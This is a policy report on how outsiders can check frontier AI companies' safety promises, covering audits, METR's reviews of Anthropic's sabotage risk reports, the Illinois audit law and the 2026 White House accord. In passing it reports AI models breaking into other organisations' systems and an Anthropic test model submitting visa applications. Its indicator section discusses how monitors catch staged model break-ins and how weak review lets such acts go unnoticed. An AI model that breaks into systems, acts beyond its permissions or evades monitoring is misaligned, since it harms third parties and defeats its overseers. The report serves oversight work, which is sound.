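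Thirteen companies pledged to take part in the OECD's framework for monitoring how the G7 Hiroshima AI code is applied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms, but not Meta or xAI. The OECD published the first nineteen reports in April 2025 (*A milestone in international AI transparency*) and now counts 25 from the first round (*Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Not all are from AI developers. The OECD also accepts reports from organisations that only use AI, and the first round included advisory and educational institutions.

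*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025) analysed the answers for the OECD. According to an OECD summary, the twenty organisations' methods of identifying risks were as varied as the risks that concerned them. The press release, as reposted in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), went further, saying leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The questionnaire can't support that conclusion, because the evidence for the steps is the companies' own descriptions of them. The narrative answers also make it hard to compare companies or to tell whether one has improved. The OECD has since revised the framework, and its next analysis will draw on reports it received by 1 September 2026.

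A company's summary of its practices can also overstate what its policy requires. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes its risk reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", but in its Responsible Scaling Policy it promises only to "work toward" such reviews. The policy requires one when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. GovAI calls the first condition "a very high bar", and Anthropic decides whether a model has met it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but had not done so for the August 2026 report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

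Self-reports are most convincing when they include something embarrassing, because a company has little reason to invent a failure. For example, Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests late.

### Answers to an outsider's questions

On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments, the accord on AI and elections, or both. It asked each company to list the specific actions it had taken, preferably under each numbered commitment, with links to evidence. It would then use these answers and the companies' earlier statements to judge whether they had kept their promises.

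ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and had signed only the election accord, replied the same day and pointed to an update it had already published. The chip designer Arm, which had also signed that accord, sent a paragraph about technology for tracing the origin of digital content. Google replied a day after the 16 January deadline and addressed the White House commitments one by one. Ellen Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon twelve days after the deadline, in general terms and without using the numbers.

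The two longer answers contain some useful facts. Amazon, for example, wrote that it had worked with other companies on ways to test its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for deception, but it did not include the results.

Neither company came close to fully addressing its promise to protect model weights. Amazon wrote about encrypting its customers' data but did not mention weights or insider threats. Google wrote that it kept its models on its own infrastructure, where it could apply its security framework, and that it had helped found an industry coalition on AI security. It did not describe who could access the weights.

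Google listed its signing of the Seoul commitments, a new promise, as evidence that it had kept its earlier promise to share information. It also listed tools it had contributed to a public research programme, but contributing tools is different from telling governments about dangerous capabilities.

A company asked broadly about its "progress" can respond with a list of achievements. If it avoids a narrower question, such as "How many employees can copy the weights of your best model?", the omission is easier to notice. Many of the questions in the Future of Life Institute's survey are narrow in this way.

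### Public documents

Outsiders who read a company's public documents can decide for themselves what to examine, and can compare a policy with last year's version or with a model card. Researchers found most of the broken and weakened promises established so far in this way, such as xAI's missed deadline and the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards.

Except for promises to publish, the method depends on how much detail the company provides. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and often omit the evaluators' methods. When evaluators aren't named, readers can't ask them what they found or how long they had.

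### Testing a model and auditing a company

Outside evaluators produce evidence that the company did not write. British and American government institutes, for example, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But most evaluators get the same access as ordinary customers. The few with more access usually work under confidential contracts, and companies can influence when they test and what they publish.

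Even a well-run test covers only the model that the evaluator received. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct result can give the wrong impression of a company:

- The evaluator tests the flagship product, while the company's staff use a riskier model with wider permissions.
- After the test, the company relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool, and the result no longer applies.
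- The model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but helps with the same harm when software breaks the task into many small steps.
- The public product is well protected, but the servers that store the weights are not, so a thief could take the model and run it without any safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor examines the company as well as its models, including its computing hardware, what it uses that hardware for, and how people there make decisions.

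If a company promises to finish its safety tests before releasing a model, only an auditor can establish that it kept the promise. An evaluator can repeat the tests and report that the model passes, but an auditor can also read the release checklist, see when each person signed it, and ask the testers whether anyone had decided to launch before the tests were finished.

AI companies have so far been more willing to discuss testing than auditing. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), published a report on outside assessments, which it treats as a complement to a company's internal processes rather than a replacement. The report does not cover wider auditing or checks of legal compliance.

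### What makes a check independent

An auditor can be a separate organisation and still depend on the company in ways that affect its findings. Its independence depends on who chooses and pays it, what it may see, who may publish the results, and whether anyone has to act on them.

The most familiar problem is that auditors depend on their clients for money. Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. They cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of the risk when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few potential clients that an auditor would find it hard to stay below that limit. If its only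 clients were the six signatories of the September 2026 White House accord, and each paid the same amount, each would provide about 17% of its revenue.

Who chooses the auditor matters for a similar reason, since a company that picks its own can look for a lenient one. Under its current policy, Anthropic selects the reviewers of its risk reports, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This is a weak test, because a team that got nine-tenths of its income from AI companies could pass it.

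Anthropic's rules on access and publication are better. Reviewers receive the risk report with only legally required redactions, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. They also assess publicly whether Anthropic was justified in withholding information.

METR tried different terms in early 2026, when it assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without METR disclosing that it had. The companies could also remove or anonymise that information. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to their redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering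 claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

METR was unusually candid in explaining that it accepted these terms because its work relies on strong relationships with the companies. The result is probably reliable in what it includes, but readers cannot know what a less dependent assessor would have added.

Most arrangements for outside review are weakest after the review is finished. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers up to a week after it goes to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so the company may have gone ahead by the time the review appears. It says it will try to move the review earlier. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and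 colleagues, 2025) considers several options, including a stricter rule that would delay certain releases or training runs until the company had fixed the most important failures.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026 alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that OpenAI's former policy chief founded to promote such audits (Fortune, 2026). The paper's main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

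| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system; some internal documents; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Several systems; samples of test logs; computing records; records of decisions; staff in many roles | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
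| 3. High | Years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At the first level, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them and might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular danger. At the second, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and might confirm that staff followed the release procedure. The fourth level is meant for situations like arms-control treaties, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

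Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they expected the second to be practical by mid-2026. They considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible without more research.

Audits of voluntary commitments should aim for the second level. A first-level audit can catch a company whose documents plainly contradict its policy, but careful outsiders can already do some of that. Comparing the policy with what people did requires logs, decision records and interviews.

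The proposal has an obvious bias, since its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, who could all expect more work if companies adopted it. The scale is still useful, mainly because it would stop a company from describing three weeks of limited testing simply as "an independent audit".

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a completed audit of this kind. Brundage and colleagues count the first as one of the earliest audits at level 1. For that review, in October 2025, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, then requested and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance. The exchange led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review.

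In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. It found the evidence generally clear but said further analysis could have improved the report in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

The third review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

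METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field in the months since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

A company's conclusion can therefore be right even though its published argument is poor, and a reader without METR's access and expertise could easily have missed the difference. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounts for Anthropic's planned corrections, so anyone can see what the criticism changed. Assessors should insist that reviewers publish both versions, because readers who see only the final one can't tell whether the first draft was good or the reviewer had to repair it.

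### Reviews of whether a company follows its framework

METR assessed Anthropic's claims about risk, not whether Anthropic had done everything its Responsible Scaling Policy required. Homewood and colleagues call the second kind of check a compliance review. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which determines whether the framework and the way a company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

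By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised regular compliance reviews. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for promising annual external audits, the highest score of the twelve companies. Anthropic got 75% because its review, due roughly once a year, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a risk report reached the board on time without considering whether the tests in it were any good. OpenAI got 50% for promising outside checks of its safeguards and security but not of its adherence to the framework. Promises of internal audits were rarer still, and Microsoft scored highest on them at 50%.

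Neither Anthropic nor G42 appears to have published the result of a compliance review. This doesn't show that they broke their promises, because Anthropic, at least, promised to commission a review but didn't promise to publish it. But at least eighteen months after they were made, the promises have given the public no additional evidence of compliance.

The value of a compliance review depends on its design. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In a more ambitious version, the accountants work with specialists in testing AI, interview staff and check a list of specific controls every twelve months. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. These controls would resemble the indicators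 that outside researchers write, but the reviewers could check each one against internal evidence.

The minimal version is almost useless to outsiders, but it may help the company's directors, who often can't see whether staff follow the framework either. Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management.

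### The Illinois audit law

Illinois will require such reviews under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 7 July 2026. Most of the act takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the audit requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, and the California and New York laws have no equivalent. Cooley (2026), another law firm, compares the requirement with the audits required under the European Union's Digital Services Act and sees a shift from disclosure to verification.

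Audits under the Illinois AI safety act begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must check each year whether the developer complies with the act and assess its internal controls. The act requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so the audit covers those too. MS Law Group adds that auditors must look for material gaps.

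The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to a short guide by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the results. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost about $1 million, so a reluctant company may not pay for a thorough audit just to avoid the fine.

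By the tests of independence, the law does well on publication and gives someone with legal powers a reason to read the findings, but it does less about who chooses and pays the auditor. Developers have to "retain" the auditor themselves, in the wording that DLA Piper (2026) quotes, so they still have an incentive to hire a friendly firm.

The larger limit, as in California, is that each company writes its own framework. The company can weaken a promise and still pass the audit if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Auditors will probably focus on the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic keep to comply with the law, so a promise made only in their voluntary frameworks could go unchecked.

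### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

Companies have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. A stolen model could do much more damage than a stolen customer list. An auditor with several AI clients might also pass one company's secrets to another.

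Other industries have dealt with similar risks. Banks and cloud companies routinely admit outside security reviewers, but may require them to read documents in a supervised room or on a monitored computer, and may show each reviewer only part of the material. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", who see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. For the most sensitive material, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

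Concerns about secrecy are therefore better met by limiting how an auditor works than by having no audit. Anthropic gave METR unredacted reports, and METR published its criticism without any apparent leak. The concerns are stronger for model weights and the details of how they are protected, but an auditor rarely needs to see these in full, let alone take them away.

Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest companies. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of the revenue of a company just large enough to fall under the Illinois law, although the cost estimates are very uncertain and may not include the time that managers, lawyers and engineers spend answering questions. Some costs are the same for a company of any size, so audits would burden smaller developers more, and a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois makes sense. If only the careful companies paid for audits, they would be at a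 disadvantage to their rivals.

The shortage of auditors is the most serious of the three problems. A lead auditor needs to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and some audits require specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Demand is likely to grow, since the White House accord of September 2026 also calls for external auditors.

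Brundage and colleagues suggest that one organisation take responsibility for each audit and hire specialists for the parts it can't do itself. Accounting firms could work with AI testing groups, for example. Lead auditors would not be allowed to own shares in the company, while others on the team would have to disclose theirs. Former employees could help with narrow technical questions soon after leaving, whereas a lead auditor might face a long waiting period.

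These compromises would increase the number of auditors quickly but make them somewhat less independent. To keep standards up, Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created only after the Enron scandal.

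## Measuring progress on the 2026 White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a good test for the methods researchers developed on older commitments, because it contains few promises and most now have dates. President Donald Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI.

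Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the 2026 accord.

Each company promised four layers of checks on its models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the wording:

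1. **Controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. **Internal team.** The company empowers a team to make sure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
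3. **External auditor.** The company partners with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
4. **Board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord explicitly covers training, and it gives outside auditing the same status as a company's own controls.

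However, the four layers deal almost entirely with who checks whom. Unlike the Seoul commitments, they set no capability threshold and no condition for halting development. A company could implement all four layers well and still release a model that most experts considered too dangerous.

The accord has no penalties either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) adds that the accord names no auditors. According to Mascellino, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

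### The task force and the December deadlines

The September accord gave no dates. The dates came from the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump set up soon after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

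The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counting from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

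Two of the Super Intelligence Force's projects could produce evidence about the accord. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord itself, so they are the obvious officials to track its progress. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

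The task force has already put some pressure on companies. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, which prompted the task force's first action. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but did not specify how many days count as a delay.

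On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) cites them from a White House statement. The last column is an assessment based on the wording of each promise.

| Deadline | Commitment | Layer | Must the public be able to see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team | No |
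| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor | No |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of directors to meet and check compliance | Board committee | No |

Only the roadmap has to be public, because a company has to announce it. The company could form a team, hire an auditor, adopt standards and convene a committee without telling anyone outside the government.

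### Changes between September and December

Some of the December promises are weaker than the September ones, or at least different. In September the companies promised an internal team to check whether the controls work, but in December they promised a team to "monitor model safety", which could describe the people who operate the controls. If those people are also the only ones checking the controls, the company has one layer instead of the two it promised. The September wording on the board committee suggests the companies meant to keep the jobs separate, since it lists the teams operating the controls separately from the internal auditors.

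The promise about the board changed more. The September text calls for a committee that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes problems. The December text only requires companies to "aim" to hold one meeting by the end of January, so a company that tried to arrange a meeting and failed would have kept its promise.

The December dates may be first steps toward the September promises, and if so, it is fine for them to be modest. But an assessor should score each company against both the September and December wordings, as with a company that revises its safety framework. Otherwise a single board meeting in January could be counted as the permanent oversight that the companies promised in September.

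The list of companies also changed between September and December, with SpaceX replacing xAI. Musk heads both companies, so he has not dropped out, but an assessor needs to know which company's directors will sit on the committee and whether they will oversee xAI's models. Google raises a similar question because the board that answers to shareholders is that of its parent company, Alphabet.

### What the companies had before they signed

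A company could meet several deadlines by renaming something it already had, so measuring progress requires a record of each company's arrangements on 29 September. Earlier evaluations provide part of that record. The governance scores below are SaferAI's ratings of what each company had promised in its safety framework as of October 2025.

| Company | Governance score | Relevant arrangements on record before the accord |
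|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | METR's reviews of its risk reports; a promise of a compliance review about once a year |
| OpenAI | 39% | METR's assessment of its internal AI agents; a promise of outside checks on safeguards and security; a safety committee |
| Nvidia | 23% | A commitment to regular safety drills |
| xAI | 19% | A published safety framework |
| Meta | 15% | METR's assessment of its internal AI agents |
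| Google | 12% | METR's assessment of its internal AI agents; a team that reviews products before launch |

METR also assessed Anthropic's internal agents, so four of the six companies had recently given non-public information to an outside organisation. That experience should make it easier for them to hire an auditor, but METR's risk assessments do not satisfy the accord. To judge whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are working, METR would need a different assignment, with access to records such as alert logs and accounts of how staff responded.

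Anthropic has come closest to promising what the accord describes, since it had already committed to compliance reviews. Publishing the next review would give the public new information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would not count as the board committee, however, because the trustees are separate from the board of directors.

xAI and Nvidia seem to have the most to build, although a company can have good arrangements that it has never described. xAI also has a poor record on dates, having missed its own deadline for a final safety framework in 2025.

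### Eight illustrative indicators

The indicators in this table are illustrative and were written for this report. Neither the White House nor the companies have adopted them. Each layer has two indicators, one for whether a body or rule exists and one for whether it works.

| Layer | Indicator | Evidence needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls: exist | By 31 January, does the company have written minimum standards for every risk the accord names, in both training and deployment? | A dated copy or a detailed summary | The company; the external auditor |
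| Controls: work | What share of staged break-ins by a model do the monitors catch within 24 hours? | Results of drills, including the number staged | The external auditor |
| Internal team: exists | By 31 December, does the company have a team with a named head who does not report to the people running the controls? | An announcement and a reporting chart | The company |
| Internal team: works | What share of the serious problems that the team raised did the company fix on time? | A dated log of problems and repairs | The company, with the auditor checking a sample |
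| External auditor: exists | By 31 December, has a named outside organisation agreed to assess the controls? | Matching statements from both sides | The company and the auditor |
| External auditor: works | Has the auditor published its own conclusion about the controls, based on internal records and interviews? | The auditor's report | The auditor |
| Board committee: exists | By 31 January, has a committee made up only of independent directors met to review compliance? | The committee's members, its written duties and the date of the meeting | The company |
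| Board committee: works | Does the committee get the auditors' reports unedited, and does it follow up on every serious finding? | Minutes or a summary of decisions | Directors; the external auditor |

The companies could supply all the evidence for the existence indicators in a page or two without revealing anything useful to a thief or a competitor. Evidence that a layer works is harder to get, and most of it depends on the external auditor. If the audit's scope is narrow or the auditor reports only in private, outsiders will have little reliable evidence about the other three layers.

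#### Testing the controls

An auditor can test the controls with drills. It stages incidents, for example by having a model try to reach a forbidden server, and records whether the company's monitors detect them. Since the auditor knows how many incidents it staged, it can calculate the share that the monitors caught. Counting real incidents instead would penalise companies that look for them.

A perfect result in a small number of drills is limited evidence that monitors are reliable. Monitors that miss 14% of staged break-ins still have about a 5% chance of catching twenty out of twenty, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. An auditor that reports "100% detection" should therefore publish the number of drills, and it should design them itself, since staff who know what is coming can prepare for it.

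#### Testing the internal team

The indicator for the internal team is easy to manipulate. A company could raise its score by classifying awkward problems as minor or by giving itself a year to fix them. The auditor would need to check a sample of the minor problems as well, and note every deadline the company extended.

Even so, a log of this kind could be very revealing. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to Duball, company emails showed that executives had pushed for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI had people who noticed the danger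 but no way to make executives respond to them. An indicator that only recorded whether OpenAI had a safety team would have missed this.

#### Testing the board committee

Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so they already publish the names of their directors and say which ones they consider independent. That makes the committee's membership fairly easy to check. But formal independence may mean little at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect directors.

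Whether the committee gets the auditors' reports unedited is a better measure than whether it has ever delayed a release. A committee can't oversee executives if it sees only what they choose to pass on. Delays are less informative because a committee at a careful company might never need to delay a release, while one at a reckless company might delay a single model for show.

### Hiring an auditor by 31 December

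The external auditor is the most important of the four layers for outsiders, but the promise to hire one is among the easiest to keep without achieving anything. The companies gave themselves 28 days to find an auditor, and auditors are in seriously short supply, so even a well-meaning company may end up hiring whoever is available.

The simplest way to meet the deadline without serving its purpose is to sign a contract and postpone the work. As Stan points out, nothing sets a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could sign on 31 December, spend the spring negotiating access, receive its first report in 2028 and still meet the deadline.

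A company could also hire an outside evaluator without getting the assessment of its monitoring and detection that it promised in September. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", and many evaluators only test models. An evaluator could try to get dangerous answers out of a public chatbot, for example, and never learn whether the company would notice an unreleased model breaking out of a test.

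The four layers also do not define "independent", so a company could pick an auditor that depends on it for much of its income.

A subtler problem is that the company decides what "operating as intended" means. Suppose its standard is that staff will review alerts about suspicious model behaviour once a week. An auditor who finds that they have done so every Monday can accurately report that the control is operating as intended. But weekly review is far too slow, because a model could break into another organisation's network on a Tuesday and have six days before anyone looked.

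The timetable makes this more likely. Companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December but have until the end of January to put minimum standards in place, so some may sign contracts before the standards to be audited exist. Hiring an auditor early could be useful if the auditor comments on the draft standards, though it would later be judging rules it had helped write. Otherwise, the company can write standards it already knows it meets.

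Finally, the public may never see the auditor's findings. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and the September wording of the four layers contains no promise to publish. The Illinois audit law, by contrast, requires publication.

#### Two hypothetical companies

The example below shows how misleading the deadline could be if assessors relied on it alone.

| | Company A | Company B |
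|---|---|---|
| Signs a contract | 30 December | 20 January |
| The auditor's job | Read the policies for one model | Check logs and interview staff across several models |
| Result | A confidential letter to the board | A public report in June |
| Hired an auditor by 31 December? | Yes | No |
| Auditor published its own conclusion on the controls? | No | Yes |

Company B broke its promise about the date, and an assessor should record that, but it did much more than Company A to let people judge its controls. If an assessor averaged the two indicators, both companies would get 50%, which would hide this difference. It is better to publish the scores for existence and performance separately, so that readers can see when a company has set up the required structure (four out of four for existence) but has not performed (none out of four for performance).

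#### What to ask on 1 January

A company that has hired a serious auditor should have no trouble answering these questions on the day it announces the contract:

- Who is the auditor, and how much of its income comes from AI companies?
- When does the work start, and when is the first report due?
- Does it cover models that only employees use?
- Can the auditor read logs and interview staff without a manager present?
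- Can it publish its conclusion without the company's approval?

The answers would give outsiders details to compare with the eventual report, such as a promised finishing date. A vague answer would not prove that the audit is a sham, since the company might still be negotiating, and a short first contract to plan the work could be more sensible than a rushed audit.

### When the indicators become measurable

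None of the eight indicators can have a final score in early December, because the first deadline has not passed. Assessors will be able to score them at different times.

| Date | What an assessor can score |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | Whether the internal team and external auditor exist, if companies disclose them; whether the roadmap is public |
| From 1 February 2027 | Whether the standards exist and the board committee has met, if companies disclose this |
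| After the first audits | Whether the controls, the internal team and the board committee work, if the auditor covers them; whether the auditor publishes its conclusion |

If a company announces nothing on 1 January, an assessor should score its internal team and its auditor as "no evidence found", because it may have put both in place privately. But the missing roadmap would be a broken promise, because the company had committed to announcing it. Scoring all three as zero would repeat the least convincing rule in the White House study of 2025.

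The government could settle the private cases quickly and with little effort if Clayton's working group asked each company for the auditor's name and the date of the board meeting, then published the answers in a table. A company would find it harder to mislead the director of national intelligence than to ignore a researcher's email.

The task force's 120 days end 43 days after the auditors' deadline and only 12 days after the deadline for standards and board meetings. A limited audit might be finished just in time, but one that compares a company's policies with its internal records would probably take longer. When the task force decides how the government should handle AI, it will probably know whether the companies have set up the four layers but have very little evidence of whether those layers work.

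### The dispute over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang told reporters that safety and innovation did not conflict and that the developers were "moving together as one".

Some signatories were more modest. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu, and Zuckerberg used the same words. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

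The best argument for the accord is that companies can learn how to audit a frontier developer long before any American law requires it. Congress is at an impasse, Trump opposes federal legislation, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. If the six companies hire capable auditors this winter, lawmakers could later copy what worked.

Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves while racing one another. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was through "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race itself. He thinks the race pushes companies into unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences. The accord does nothing to slow the race. A company that discovers a serious weakness in its controls will still have to choose between fixing it and keeping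 up with its rivals, and its board committee will face the same commercial pressure as its executives.

Trump gave the models' complexity as a reason for relying on the companies, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." If that were true, it would be an argument against the accord's third layer, since an external auditor has to get into the models. METR's work inside four of the six companies suggests that outsiders can do this when they have the skills and the access.

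The two sides disagree mostly about incentives. The performance indicators would provide more direct evidence on this than the existence indicators, which will not settle it because a company can hire an auditor and form a committee whichever side is right. Pascal's position would look too pessimistic if auditors published serious criticisms and companies delayed models to address them. Sacks's position would be hard to defend if every auditor reported no problems while models continued to break into other people's systems.

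The accord may also have more legal force than its signatories expected. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers. California is already suing OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about its safety controls. If that argument succeeds in court, a company that announces an independent audit in December and never lets the auditor see its records could face legal liability as well as a low score.
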